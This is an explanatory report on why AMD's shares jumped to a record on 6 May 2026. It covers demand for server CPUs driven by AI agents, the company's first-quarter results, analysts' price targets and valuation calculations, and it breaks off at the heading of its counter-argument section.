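# AMD's record share price of May 2026 and the demand for AI server processors

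## AMD's business and the terms needed to follow the story

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs computer chips. On 6 May 2026 its shares rose about 19% to a record. The day before, AMD had reported that revenue from data centers, the buildings full of computers behind online services and AI, had grown 57% in a year. It had also raised its forecast for server processors, a kind of chip much older than the AI boom. In November 2025 AMD had expected industry-wide sales of these processors to grow 18% a year. It now expected growth of more than 35% a year and a market of over $120 billion by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *AMD shares soar to new record after AI demand fuels blockbuster forecast* (2026). AMD attributed the higher forecast to AI, particularly AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps instead of answering one question.

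### What AMD sells and who makes it

AMD started in Silicon Valley in 1969 and for decades ran its own factories. It spun them off in 2009 as a separate company, GlobalFoundries, and now pays other companies to make the chips it designs. AMD's *2025 Annual Report* names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the maker of its main processors. GlobalFoundries still makes some older designs, and Samsung and another Taiwanese firm, UMC, make some of its programmable chips. Outsourcing spares AMD the enormous cost of chip factories, but if demand jumps, AMD has to get more capacity from TSMC, which has other large customers. Intel, AMD's main rival in processors for PCs and servers, has its own factories.

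AMD's revenue rose 34% in 2025 to $34.6 billion. The split below comes from the company's annual report and its *Form 10-K/A* (2026), a corrected version of its yearly filing with the US securities regulator.

| Business | Main products | 2025 revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | EPYC server processors, Instinct AI chips, networking chips | $16.6 billion | 48% |
| Client | Ryzen processors for desktop and laptop PCs | $10.6 billion | 31% |
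| Gaming | Custom chips for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox, Radeon graphics chips | $3.9 billion | 11% |
| Embedded | Chips inside cars, aircraft, factory machines and telecoms equipment | $3.5 billion | 10% |

Most of this story concerns the first row. However, AMD reports server processors and AI chips together in its Data Center segment, so outsiders can't tell from the segment's growth rate alone which of the two is selling. The segment has also become far more important to AMD. Its revenue was $2 billion in 2020, about 17% of the company's total, according to a presentation to analysts by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su (Su, 2025). *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that the share had reached 64% by the third quarter of 2026.

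A large part of AMD's data center sales goes to hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. AMD says its sales arrangements typically don't require customers to buy a minimum amount, and that customers may revise or cancel some orders without penalty. Strong demand therefore doesn't guarantee future revenue for AMD.

### The machines behind an AI service

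The central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip in every computer. It runs the operating system, databases and ordinary programs. A CPU has a modest number of powerful cores. Each core can run its own list of instructions and switch to different instructions depending on earlier results. AMD's largest current server CPUs have 192 cores.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of calculating units, much simpler than those in a CPU, that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers first wanted this for drawing images, but it also suits AI, because AI models mostly do huge numbers of multiplications and additions. The industry term "accelerator" covers GPUs and any other chip that does this arithmetic in place of the CPU.

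A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network. An ordinary server may contain only CPUs, while an AI server contains both CPUs and GPUs. *Make Room for AI*, a slide deck by Bassett from AMD's server unit, lists an AI server that AMD used for a test, with two EPYC CPUs and eight Nvidia GPUs, a CPU-to-GPU ratio of 1:4. The CPUs in such a machine act as the head node, which means they manage the GPUs and keep them supplied with data. AMD can therefore sell CPUs for a machine even when the far more expensive GPUs come from its biggest competitor.

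Data centers stack servers in tall metal cabinets called racks. Chip companies have begun to sell whole racks as single products because a large AI model needs many GPUs working together over very fast connections. AMD's version is Helios, which combines its MI450-series Instinct GPUs, EPYC CPUs and networking chips. EPYC generations are named after Italian cities and towns. Genoa and Turin, the fourth and fifth generations, were on sale in May 2026, while Venice and Verano were still to come.

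AI servers do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing vast amounts of text or other data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Both rely heavily on accelerators.

An AI agent adds work for the CPU. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a software bug. The model, running on GPUs, picks a file to open, and ordinary software, running on a CPU, opens it. The model then writes a correction, and a CPU builds the program and runs its tests. If the tests fail, the results go back to the model and the loop starts again, perhaps dozens of times. A chatbot that answers one question from memory creates very little of this work.

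AMD had noticed this well before May 2026. McNamara (2025), a presentation by the head of AMD's server business, Dan McNamara, listed four uses for CPUs in AI: serving as head nodes, processing and storing data, running some models without a GPU, and carrying out the actions of agents. Agents clearly add to the work of CPUs, given how they work, but the amount is much harder to estimate. The value of AMD's May forecast depends largely on that amount.

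### The terms investors use

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by the number of its shares. AMD's shares closed at $143.81 on 27 June 2025, when those held by outside investors were worth about $232.3 billion. AMD had roughly 1.63 billion shares at the end of January 2026, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to its market value. Investors buy shares for the profits they expect in future years, so a forecast about 2030 can move the price within hours.

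Guidance is a company's own forecast of its coming results. AMD gives it as a midpoint and a margin. In May 2026, for example, it expected revenue of about $11.2 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus $300 million (AMD, 2026). The consensus forecast is the average of what outside analysts expect. For the third quarter of 2025, analysts expected revenue of $8.75 billion and AMD reported $9.246 billion, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025), so AMD beat the consensus by almost 6%. Share prices tend to respond more to that gap than to growth itself, because they already reflect the growth investors expected.

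AMD reports profit in two ways. GAAP profit follows the standard US accounting rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles. Non-GAAP profit is the company's own adjusted figure, which excludes items it considers unrelated to its core operations. For the fourth quarter of 2025, AMD reported GAAP profit of $0.92 a share and non-GAAP profit of $1.53 a share.

AMD lists the adjustments line by line. The largest added back 34 cents for the gradual write-off of patents and similar assets that came with companies it had bought. Another added back 29 cents for shares given to employees as pay. AMD also subtracted 17 cents of gains on its investments. There is a reasonable case for ignoring the write-offs, because no cash leaves the company when they are recorded. Pay in shares is harder to ignore because it is a real cost to the other shareholders, who each end up owning a slightly smaller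 part of AMD.

The forward earnings multiple is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. If a share costs $200 and analysts expect $5 of profit, the multiple is 40. Paying 40 times next year's profit makes sense only if the buyer expects profits to keep growing well beyond that year. Analysts usually forecast AMD's profit on a non-GAAP basis. On the figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, using GAAP profit instead would have made the multiple about two-thirds higher.

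A product's addressable market is the yearly sales open to all its suppliers. Su estimated the addressable market for data center chips at about $200 billion in 2025 and more than $1 trillion in 2030. AMD's data center revenue in 2025 was about 8% of that year's estimate. These are AMD's internal projections, and a company has an interest in describing its market as large. Even if the market forecast is correct, AMD's future share is uncertain.

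### AMD's position before May 2026

AMD's older Opteron line of server CPUs reached a 26% share at its height, according to Wccftech's *AMD Achieves Huge Server Milestone As EPYC Chips Exceed Opteron's Market Share*, but AMD then lost nearly all of it. The first EPYC chips went on sale in 2017, and AMD ended that year with 0.8% of unit sales. The market research firm Mercury Research put the share at 7.1% at the end of 2020, 17.6% two years later and 25.1% at the end of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD gained consumer desktop and laptop CPU market share in 2024*. These counts cover only x86 chips, the family that AMD and Intel both make and that runs the same software. They leave out rival designs that use technology from the British company Arm. TechRadar attributes the gains to cloud and business customers who wanted more cores and more performance for each watt of electricity.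 An analyst in ITPro's *AMD's patient roadmap has become a highway to success* also credits AMD with delivering new chips as promised. By the second quarter of 2025, AMD was a strong second to Intel, and its strength was in more expensive chips. AMD (2025) cites Mercury estimates of 27.3% of units and 41.0% of revenue, which imply that its average server chip sold for nearly twice as much as the average chip from the rest of the market.

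AMD was also a distant second in AI accelerators. It reported Data Center revenue of $5.4 billion for the last quarter of 2025, including sales of server CPUs. Nvidia (2026) reported $62.3 billion for the quarter that ended four weeks later, more than eleven times as much. Su told analysts in November 2025 that she saw a "very clear path" to a double-digit share of the data center AI market (CRN Asia, *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share*, 2025), which implies that AMD's share was below 10% at the time. AMD had signed up OpenAI and Meta for very large GPU deployments but had yet to make the main deliveries.

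### Why AI had looked like a GPU story

Given these numbers, investors understandably thought of AI as a matter of GPUs, where most of the money went. PC Gamer (2024) reported that AMD's quarterly data center revenue had passed Intel's for the first time, at $3.5 billion against $3.3 billion. Nvidia's data center business had just taken in $26.3 billion in a quarter, almost four times as much as the other two combined. AI servers needed CPUs, but only in a supporting role. If each server has two CPUs for its eight GPUs, the number of CPUs AI will need is the number of GPUs divided by four.

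AMD's own forecasts also gave investors in late 2025 reason to think that its future in AI depended on Instinct and that extra CPU sales would be a bonus. Bassett showed the market for AI accelerators growing from $45 billion in 2023 to more than $500 billion in 2028, while McNamara expected AI to add about $30 billion to demand for CPUs by 2030. At the same event, Su set a target of more than 80% yearly growth for data center AI revenue.

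But Su's slides from that day also mention an "explosion of agentic workloads" and say that AI was driving growing demand for CPUs. So the idea that agents need CPUs was nearly six months old when the shares jumped. The new element in May 2026 was AMD's estimate of the market's size.

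## What AMD reported on 5 May and how the market reacted on 6 May

AMD published its first-quarter results on Tuesday 5 May 2026, after the US stock market closed. Su and AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, began a conference call with analysts at 5pm New York time. Some investors traded the shares that evening in the smaller after-hours market, but most had their first chance to respond on Wednesday 6 May.

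### The first-quarter results

These are the main figures that AMD published for the three months to 28 March.

| | First quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $10.25 billion | up 38% | flat |
| Data Center revenue | $5.8 billion | up 57% | up 7% |
| Client and Gaming revenue | $3.6 billion | up 23% | down 9% |
| Embedded revenue | $873 million | up 6% | down 8% |
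| GAAP profit per share | $0.84 | up 91% | down 9% |
| Non-GAAP profit per share | $1.37 | up 43% | down 10% |
| Free cash flow | $2.6 billion | up 253% | up 23% |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. AMD's first-quarter figure was a company record.

Total revenue rose by $2.8 billion from a year earlier, and the Data Center segment supplied $2.1 billion of that. Total revenue did not grow from the previous quarter. Sales of PC, game console and embedded chips fell, which AMD attributed mostly to the season, and higher data center sales only just made up the difference.

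On the call, AMD (2026) said server CPU revenue had grown more than 50% in a year and had set a record for the fourth quarter in a row. Sales to cloud companies and sales to other businesses had each grown more than 50%. Revenue from AI accelerators had also grown over the year, but it slipped from the previous quarter because AMD sold less in China. Server CPUs therefore almost certainly supplied all of the segment's growth since December. This was hard to tell from the published totals. Thomas O'Malley, an analyst at Barclays, calculated from them that GPU revenue seemed to have risen, and Su had to correct him on the call.

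The growth came mainly from selling more chips rather than charging more for each. Su said both unit sales and average prices had risen from a year earlier, unit sales much more than prices, and that AMD was shipping many older Genoa chips as well as the newer Turin.

Profit was less impressive than revenue. Non-GAAP gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, fell from 57% to 55% in a quarter, while operating expenses rose 5%. The Data Center segment's revenue rose $395 million from the previous quarter, but its operating profit fell from $1.75 billion to $1.6 billion, which was still above the $0.9 billion of a year earlier.

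GAAP profit per share rose 91% and the non-GAAP figure rose 43%, but both versions of net profit grew by about $0.7 billion over the year. The GAAP percentage is higher because GAAP profit started from a smaller base. It deducts write-offs on past acquisitions, which barely changed over the year.

### The results against expectations

Analysts had expected a good quarter, so the 38% growth wasn't itself a surprise. CNA's *AMD forecasts revenue above expectations on strong AI demand, shares jump 12%* gives the consensus forecasts collected by the data firm LSEG.

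| | Analysts expected | AMD reported or forecast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $9.89 billion | $10.25 billion | 3.7% higher |
| First-quarter Data Center revenue | $5.64 billion | $5.78 billion | 2.4% higher |
| First-quarter non-GAAP profit per share | $1.29 | $1.37 | 6.2% higher |
| Second-quarter revenue | $10.52 billion | about $11.2 billion | 6.5% higher |
| Second-quarter gross margin | 55.4% | about 56% | 0.6 points higher |

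Other firms poll different analysts and get slightly different averages, but the differences are too small to matter here. Associated Press' *Advanced Micro* (2026), for instance, used a Zacks survey with an average forecast of $9.85 billion in first-quarter revenue and $1.30 a share in profit.

The Data Center segment beat its forecast by only about $0.14 billion, out of a total beat of $0.36 billion, so more than half of the first-quarter surprise came from AMD's other businesses. Su told analysts that PC chips had sold a little better than AMD expected. The first-quarter results alone don't seem to explain why investors revalued AMD as a data center company.

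The outlook was the bigger surprise. AMD forecast second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion to $11.5 billion, and even the bottom of that range was almost $0.4 billion above the consensus. The midpoint would be 46% higher than a year earlier and 9% higher than in the first quarter. AMD expected server CPU revenue to grow more than 70% year on year, compared with just over 50% in the first quarter. It expected revenue from both server CPUs and AI accelerators to grow at least 10% from the previous quarter.

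Timothy Arcuri of UBS calculated on the call that the guidance implied server CPU revenue would rise 25% to 30% from the first quarter to the second, and asked how much of the rise came from higher prices. Su replied that most of it again came from selling more units. She said AMD was raising some prices to share its own higher costs with customers, because supplies were tight throughout the industry. Hu added that average prices were also rising because each new generation of chips has more cores.

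AMD doesn't give guidance for profit per share, but its other guidance is enough to estimate it. The slides in AMD (2026) list a gross margin of about 56%, operating expenses of about $3.3 billion, $60 million of other income, a 13% tax rate and about 1.66 billion shares. On revenue of $11.2 billion, that implies non-GAAP profit of about $1.59 a share, 16% more than in the first quarter. The implied operating margin, which is operating profit as a percentage of revenue, rises from 25% to between 26% and 27%.

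AMD was planning for lower PC shipments in the second half of 2026, and it expected gaming revenue in that half to fall more than 20% from the first half. AI data centers were buying so many memory chips that the chips had become scarce and expensive, which was pushing up the price of PCs and consoles.

AMD gave formal guidance only for the second quarter and spoke about the rest of 2026 in general terms, although Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Jumps to New High on AMD Earnings* says it raised its full-year forecast. On the call, Su said strong server CPU growth would continue through the second half and into 2027. She also doubled AMD's forecast for the server CPU market in 2030, and said the largest customers for the MI450 GPUs now planned to buy more than AMD had first assumed. She saw "a clear path" to beating AMD's long-term targets, which included yearly profit of more than $20 a share, compared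 with the $1.37 a share it had just earned in a quarter.

### The share price on 5 and 6 May

News reports gave different figures for the jump in AMD's shares, mostly because they took the price at different times. The table lists them. The changes in market value are based on 1.631 billion shares, AMD's average share count for the first quarter, except for the figure in quotation marks, which comes from Reuters.

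| Moment | Share price | Rise from the 5 May close | Added market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May, close | $355.26 | – | – |
| 5 May, late trading | about $398 to $414 | 12% to 16.5% | $70 billion to $96 billion |
| 6 May, 11:05am | $407.16 | 14.6% | $85 billion |
| 6 May, Reuters report during trading | about $422 | 18.9% | "more than $110 billion" |
| 6 May, highest price | $430.60 | 21.2% | $123 billion |
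| 6 May, close | $421.39 | 18.6% | $108 billion |

CNA reported a 12% rise in AMD's shares in late trading, and The Straits Times reported 16.5%. Both reports include the new CPU market forecast, so the difference between the two figures can't show how much investors valued that forecast.

*Stock Market Update* (2026), a running commentary by Briefing.com, gives the morning price. Reuters' figures, which the Cyprus Mail carried, date from later in the day. Reuters said AMD would add more than $110 billion in market value if the gain held, and nearly all of the gain held. The shares closed about 2% below the day's high, which Barchart gives as $430.60.

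AllMind AI's *Stock Market Today, May 6* (2026) gives AMD's closing price as $421.39. The edition of *Stock Market Update* (2026) from 25 minutes after the close gives $421.47, probably from a later trade. Either price values AMD at about $687 billion, up from $579 billion the day before. Barchart's market value of $665.9 billion implies a share price of about $408, so it is most likely from a later day.

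It was AMD's largest one-day rise since October 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Wall Street Highlights*. Investors traded 85.2 million shares, more than double the usual number but only about 5% of the company. The other 95% gained value only because those trades set a higher share price.

### Other news that day

Other chip companies' shares rose along with AMD's on 6 May. Arm closed up 13.6% and Intel 4.5%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX), which tracks large US-listed chip companies, also gained 4.5%. Reuters had reported smaller gains for all three during trading, when the phone chip maker Qualcomm was up 5.1%.

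AMD's news probably caused a good part of this. A larger CPU market would help every company that sells CPUs or CPU designs, and Intel's shares had already risen 4.5% in late trading on 5 May, right after AMD's results. But some companies had news of their own. The server maker Super Micro rose 24.5% after it forecast higher sales and profit than analysts expected. Nvidia rose 5.7% the day it announced a partnership with the glassmaker Corning to make more optical parts for AI data centers in the US.

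Investors also had good news from the Middle East on 6 May. The US and Iran had been at war since late February, which had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed up oil prices. According to The Straits Times' *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records; AMD results spark AI stock rally* (2026), sources said that day that the two governments were close to agreeing on a one-page memorandum to end the war. Brent crude fell about 8%, to $101 a barrel. Cheaper oil eases inflation, which makes it easier for central banks to keep interest rates down, and lower rates generally help shares. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 1.5%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose 2%.

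The peace news can explain only a little of AMD's gain. If AMD had kept pace with the S&P 500, it would have added about $8 billion in market value. Keeping pace with the SOX would have added about $26 billion, but that overstates the effect of outside news, since AMD is a large chip company and its results helped lift the index. The timing also suggests that the peace news had little effect, because AMD was already up by as much as 16.5% on the evening of 5 May, within hours of its results.

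### What the gain implied

AMD's second-quarter guidance was about $0.7 billion above the consensus. A rough calculation can show how much of the $108 billion gain this explains.

If AMD took in the extra $0.7 billion every quarter, its revenue would rise by $2.8 billion a year. At the first quarter's non-GAAP operating margin of 25%, that would add $0.7 billion of operating profit, or $0.61 billion after tax at 13%. Investors were paying about 42 times expected yearly profit for AMD's shares, according to Reuters, so an extra $0.61 billion a year would be worth about $26 billion. Leaving out the tax would give $29 billion. Either way, the better outlook explains only about a quarter of the day's gain.

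The 25% margin may be too low. AMD doesn't need to hire a new research team for each batch of chips it sells, so additional sales should be more profitable than average ones. The table shows the same calculation with higher margins.

| Margin on the extra revenue | Extra yearly profit after tax | Value at 42 times profit | Share of the $108 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (AMD's operating margin) | $0.61 billion | $26 billion | 24% |
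| 40% | $0.97 billion | $41 billion | 38% |
| 56% (AMD's expected gross margin) | $1.36 billion | $57 billion | 53% |
| 100% (chips that cost nothing to make) | $2.44 billion | $102 billion | 95% |

The 56% row assumes that AMD makes and sells the extra chips with no increase in operating expenses. That is about the most generous realistic assumption, and it still leaves almost half of the gain unexplained. Even the absurd case in the last row falls short of $108 billion.

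The multiple is also uncertain. Barchart puts AMD at 70.55 times expected profit, not 42, by dividing the share price by a 2026 forecast of $5.95 a share. That forecast seems to count profit more strictly than AMD does, since Barchart's figure for the second quarter is $1.23 a share and AMD's guidance implies $1.59. Using 70.55 in the first row raises the $26 billion to $43 billion, which is 40% of the gain.

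The calculation could also give too high a figure, because it assumes the extra sales will last. Peter Boockvar, a market strategist quoted by NDTV Profit, wondered that day how much of the recent surge in chip orders came from customers who feared shortages and ordered two or three times what they needed. Such orders raise revenue for a few quarters and then stop. If the extra $0.7 billion came only once, it would add about $0.15 billion to AMD's profit after tax and almost nothing to its value.

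So most of the gain must have come from something other than the second quarter. The rest can be described as investors paying a higher multiple of profit. If yearly profit rose by $0.61 billion and nothing else changed, that multiple had to rise by about 14% for the shares to reach the closing price. It rose from 42 to about 48 if Reuters calculated its figure of 42 from the price before the jump, or from about 37 to 42 if Reuters used the price afterward.

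But a higher multiple isn't really a separate explanation, because it rises whenever investors expect more profit beyond the next year. It can also rise because they see less risk, or because they are excited and others are buying. The share price alone can't distinguish between these reasons.

We can check whether AMD's forecasts for later years were large enough to justify the rise. Subtracting $26 billion from the day's gain leaves $82 billion. If investors want a return of 10% a year, that has to grow to about $126 billion by the end of 2030. If AMD's shares then trade at 25 times yearly profit, a lower multiple that suits an older, slower-growing business, AMD needs about $5 billion of extra profit a year. With a 25% margin before tax and a 13% tax rate, that takes about $23 billion of extra sales a year.

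AMD had raised its forecast for the 2030 server CPU market by about $60 billion. To sell an extra $23 billion, AMD would need to win a little under 40% of that increase. Su said on the call that AMD was aiming for more than half of the whole market. On these figures, a gain of $108 billion was a fairly measured response to the new forecast, provided it was right. Larger GPU sales could also supply some of the profit, which would reduce the extra CPU sales AMD needed.

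The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If investors want a return of 15% a year and the multiple in 2030 is only 20, AMD needs about $35 billion of extra sales, or almost 60% of the additional market. That is more than the share AMD had at the time, and AMD would have to win it from Intel, Arm-based rivals and cloud companies that design their own chips.

The calculation also covers only one day's gain and takes AMD's $579 billion value on 5 May as given. The shares had already risen about 65% since the start of the year, and some buyers in those months were probably betting on CPUs for AI agents before Su raised the forecast.

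## The case that the rise was justified

Paying about $420 for an AMD share on 6 May made sense only if there was reason to expect far higher profits within a few years. Su gave most of the reasons on the conference call the evening before, and analysts at banks and brokers added estimates over the following weeks. Their argument has six premises.

1. AI use is moving from training to inference and agents. At a Bank of America conference on 2 June, AMD's head of investor relations, Matt Ramsay, said that inference was starting to replace training as the main reason for AI spending, and that agents were taking over from chatbots at the same time (AMD (2026) is the transcript). The investment bank Evercore ISI had questioned companies in the AI supply chain and heard that inference would lead by the end of 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Evercore ISI Raises Price Target on Advanced Micro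 Devices*. The speed of the shift to agents affects how large the server CPU market could become.

2. Agents need many more CPUs. Su said AI data centers used to install one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, mainly as head nodes. She now saw the ratio moving toward 1:1, and could imagine CPUs outnumbering GPUs if agents became common enough. Hu told the June conference that agents would account for more than half of the server CPU market AMD was forecasting. Whether AI agents really need as many CPUs as GPUs is the main technical question in the whole argument.

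3. This demand adds to GPU demand and doesn't replace it. Vivek Arya, Bank of America's chip analyst, asked Su on the May call whether CPUs would grow at the expense of GPUs. She called the new demand "largely additive", because AI models still need all their accelerators and agents then create extra work for CPUs. But she also said CPUs would take up a larger part of each gigawatt of computing, which could leave less room for GPUs where electricity is scarce. The size of the server CPU market therefore depends partly on what customers can afford and power.

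4. AMD will win a growing share. Su was aiming for more than half of server CPU revenue, and Hu put AMD's share in the first quarter at 46%. Su argued that ordinary computing, head nodes and agents each need different CPUs, which favors a company with a wide range. She said even cloud companies with their own CPU designs were still buying many from outside suppliers. Investors had to judge whether AMD had overtaken Intel and could keep gaining, including against Arm-based chips.

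5. AMD's GPU business will reach tens of billions of dollars a year in 2027. Su said AMD already knew which data centers many of those GPUs would go into. Meta had agreed to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of them, a deal that City AM's *AMD stock soars as AI chip demand drives quarterly results* valued at almost $60 billion over five years. All this assumed that Helios and the new chips inside it would arrive as promised.

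6. Profit will grow faster than sales. Design costs don't rise with each extra chip sold, but AMD's first quarter gave this premise only weak support. Operating profit rose 43% and revenue 38%, but operating expenses rose 42%. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein complained on the call that AMD kept overshooting its own spending forecasts. Hu also said the MI450 would earn a lower gross margin than AMD's average. Whether profits would catch up with the share price depended heavily on this premise.

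### Who believed it, and how much of it

Matt Britzman, an analyst at the British investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, said AMD's appeal no longer rested only on challenging Nvidia in GPUs, because demanding AI work would need both GPUs and CPUs. Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot made a similar point in *AMD delivers standout growth as AI boosts data centre revenues* (2026) and added that AMD was taking meaningful CPU market share from Intel.

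Evercore expected AI agents to raise demand for CPUs as well as GPUs, according to Barchart. Thomas O'Malley of Barclays also cited agents' need for CPUs when he raised his target price again about a month after the call.

Arya made the broadest case. The Miami Herald's *Bank of America raises AMD stock price target* (2026) reported that on 13 May his team raised its 2030 forecast for server CPUs from $80 billion to $110 billion, and its forecast for AI accelerators from $1.0 trillion to $1.2 trillion. Raising both forecasts implies that the team expected CPU demand to add to accelerator demand rather than replace it. Arya also thought AMD could win more very large GPU customers without offering them warrants, which are rights to buy its shares cheaply. AMD had given warrants to OpenAI and Meta.

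Morgan Stanley accepted the argument about CPUs but not yet the one about GPUs. It called the MI450 rack a "show-me" story because customers wanted to test the racks before committing to firm numbers, according to Mahoning Matters' *Morgan Stanley drops massive AMD stock price target after earnings* (2026).

### The brokers' price targets

A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share should cost, usually in about a year. At least 20 brokerages raised their targets for AMD after the results, according to the Cyprus Mail, and Evercore's was the highest, at $579. The table shows six of these targets. Analysts usually set a target by multiplying a forecast of profit per share by a multiple they consider fair, and the last two columns give the forecast and the multiple where available.

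| Firm | Old target | New target | Profit per share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evercore ISI | $358 | $579 | – | – |
| Bernstein | $265 | $525 | over $14 in 2027 | up to 37 |
| Bank of America (13 May) | $450 | $500 | about $11.90 in 2027 | 42 |
| Goldman Sachs | $240 | $450 | $15 in a "normalized" year | 30 |
| Wedbush | $400 | $450 | – | – |
| Morgan Stanley | $360 | $410 | $11.10 in 2027 | 37 |

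Bank of America's profit figure is its price target divided by its multiple, and Bernstein's multiple is its price target divided by its profit forecast. Bernstein's forecast comes from Mahoning Matters' *Bernstein ramps AMD stock price target after earnings* (2026), and Goldman's calculation comes from TIKR's *Goldman and Bernstein Just Doubled Their AMD Price Targets*.

The twenty higher price targets are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because analysts published many of them after the shares had jumped, and some were below the new price. Morgan Stanley's target of $410 and Jefferies' of $415 were both below AMD's 6 May close of $421, and Citigroup's was still $248.

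Some of the target increases also had little to do with AMD's profits. Morgan Stanley's old target of $360 used a multiple of about 32, which implied a profit of about $11.25 a share in 2027. Its new profit forecast was slightly lower, so the whole increase came from the higher multiple. Morgan Stanley justified that multiple partly by noting that investors were paying higher multiples for similar companies, including Intel. This is a reasonable way to compare shares with one another, but it can't show whether the whole group is too expensive.

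Goldman's upgrade is more informative. In November 2025 its analyst James Schneider rated AMD neutral, with a $210 price target. He thought AMD's long-term goals were achievable but saw limited upside until sales to OpenAI became clearer, according to Benzinga's *AMD Sets Ambitious AI, Earnings Goals Through 2030* (2025). In May 2026 he recommended buying the shares even though he still had limited visibility into the OpenAI business. He cited CPU demand from agents and the GPU deal with Meta, and his profit forecasts for 2027 and 2028 were about 20% above the consensus, according to Mahoning Matters' *Goldman Sachs upgrades AMD stock, doubles price target after strong earnings report* (2026).

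Analysts kept raising their price targets. Barclays had raised its target from $500 to $665 by early June, according to Insider Monkey's *CPU Demand Rapidly Rising Amid Expanding Agentic AI, Says Barclays*. On 12 June, Arya raised his target to $560 and his 2030 forecast for server CPUs to more than $170 billion, as TIKR's *AMD Stock Rose 130% in 2026* (2026) reported.

### From $20 of profit to a share price

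Most of these targets are based on expected profits in 2027. AMD (2025) set a longer-term goal of more than $20 of non-GAAP profit per share within three to five years, along with revenue growth above 35% a year and an operating margin above 35%. Su said in May that AMD could beat these goals, but she didn't name a year.

AMD's other goals suggest a date for reaching $20 a share. If revenue grows 35% a year from $34.6 billion in 2025 and the operating margin reaches 35%, profit would be about $16 a share in 2028, $21 in 2029 and $28 in 2030. These figures use the 13% tax rate and 1.66 billion shares from AMD's May guidance. Profit would therefore reach $20 a share in 2029, or slightly later if customers use their warrants to buy shares. Meta's warrant alone covers up to 160 million shares, which would reduce the 2029 figure to about $19. Bernstein was more optimistic and thought close to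 $20 was plausible in 2028, "assuming the AI boom continues".

A buyer then has to guess the multiple. On 6 May investors were paying about 42 times expected profit for AMD and 21 times for Nvidia. AMD's five-year average was 30. Suppose that at the end of 2028 investors expect AMD to earn $20 a share in 2029 and pay 30 times that. The shares would then cost $600. To earn 10% a year until then, someone buying in May 2026 could pay at most $466. The table repeats the calculation for other years and multiples.

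| Multiple | $20 earned in 2028 | $20 earned in 2029 | $20 earned in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (Nvidia in May 2026) | $359 | $326 | $296 |
| 30 (AMD's five-year average) | $512 | $466 | $424 |
| 42 (AMD in May 2026) | $717 | $652 | $593 |

The best argument that the price was reasonable is that the $421 close is almost exactly what the shares are worth if AMD takes until 2030 to earn $20 a share and its multiple falls back to 30. A buyer who trusted AMD's target didn't need the profits to come early or other investors to keep paying 42 times profit. Anyone who wanted 15% a year would have to lower the valuation by 7% to 15%, depending on the year AMD reached $20, and would then need it to get there sooner.

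The bottom row looks too optimistic. AMD's multiple had already fallen to about 31 by November 2026, according to CNA's *AMD shares jump as AI-driven data-center strength fuels growth outlook*. Britzman's firm, Hargreaves Lansdown, expected it to fall further. Its *AMD (Q3 Results)* argued that AMD was coming to resemble Nvidia and Broadcom, whose shares trade at much lower multiples. At Nvidia's May multiple, $421 was too much to pay for AMD even if it earned $20 a share in 2028.

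### The premise that matters most

The table is based on earnings of $20 a share. At a 35% operating margin, AMD would need about $109 billion in yearly sales to earn that much, roughly three times its 2025 revenue. If its PC, gaming and embedded businesses grow 10% a year, as AMD intended, and it wins half of a server CPU market that grows steadily to $120 billion in 2030, GPUs would have to bring in the rest. That would be $52 billion to earn $20 a share in 2028, $38 billion in 2029 or $20 billion in 2030.

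Under AMD's old forecast of a $60 billion CPU market, the 2030 figure would have been $50 billion. The new forecast therefore made the $20 target much less dependent on GPUs, where AMD was far behind Nvidia. That helps explain why investors responded so strongly to news about CPUs, an older kind of chip.

GPUs still matter most. The next table shows the 2029 case with one premise failing at a time. It assumes a gross margin of 55%, the bottom of AMD's target range, and operating expenses that stay at about $22 billion a year even when sales fall short. The operating margin row instead keeps sales at $109 billion and raises costs.

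| What happens by 2029 | Profit per share | Value in May 2026 at a multiple of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Every premise holds | $20.0 | $466 |
| AMD's share of server CPU revenue stays at 46% | $19.0 | $442 |
| The CPU market grows only 18% a year | $14.5 | $338 |
| The operating margin stays at 25% | $14.3 | $333 |
| GPU sales reach $10 billion instead of $38 billion | $11.9 | $277 |

The last row slightly understates profit, because AMD loses less profit on a missing GPU sale than on an average sale across the company. But even if GPUs have a gross margin of only 45%, profit comes to $13.3 a share, still the lowest in the table. AMD had a large and growing CPU business to fall back on if demand from AI agents was weaker than expected, but most of its future GPU sales had to come from the MI450 series, and customers had only begun to receive samples of it.

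RBC Capital Markets reached a similar conclusion on the day of the jump, praising AMD's CPU results but saying the shares would need a successful GPU launch to keep outperforming, according to MT Newswires' *Advanced Micro Devices CPU Momentum Strong, GPU Upside Key for Outperformance* (2026). In September AMD narrowed the "tens of billions" Su had promised for 2027 to expected GPU sales in the low $40 billions, according to International Business Times Australia's *AMD Stock Climbs After Management Lifts 2027 Data Center Outlook* (2026). That would already exceed the $38 billion that the 2029 case requires.

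## The case that the price had run too far

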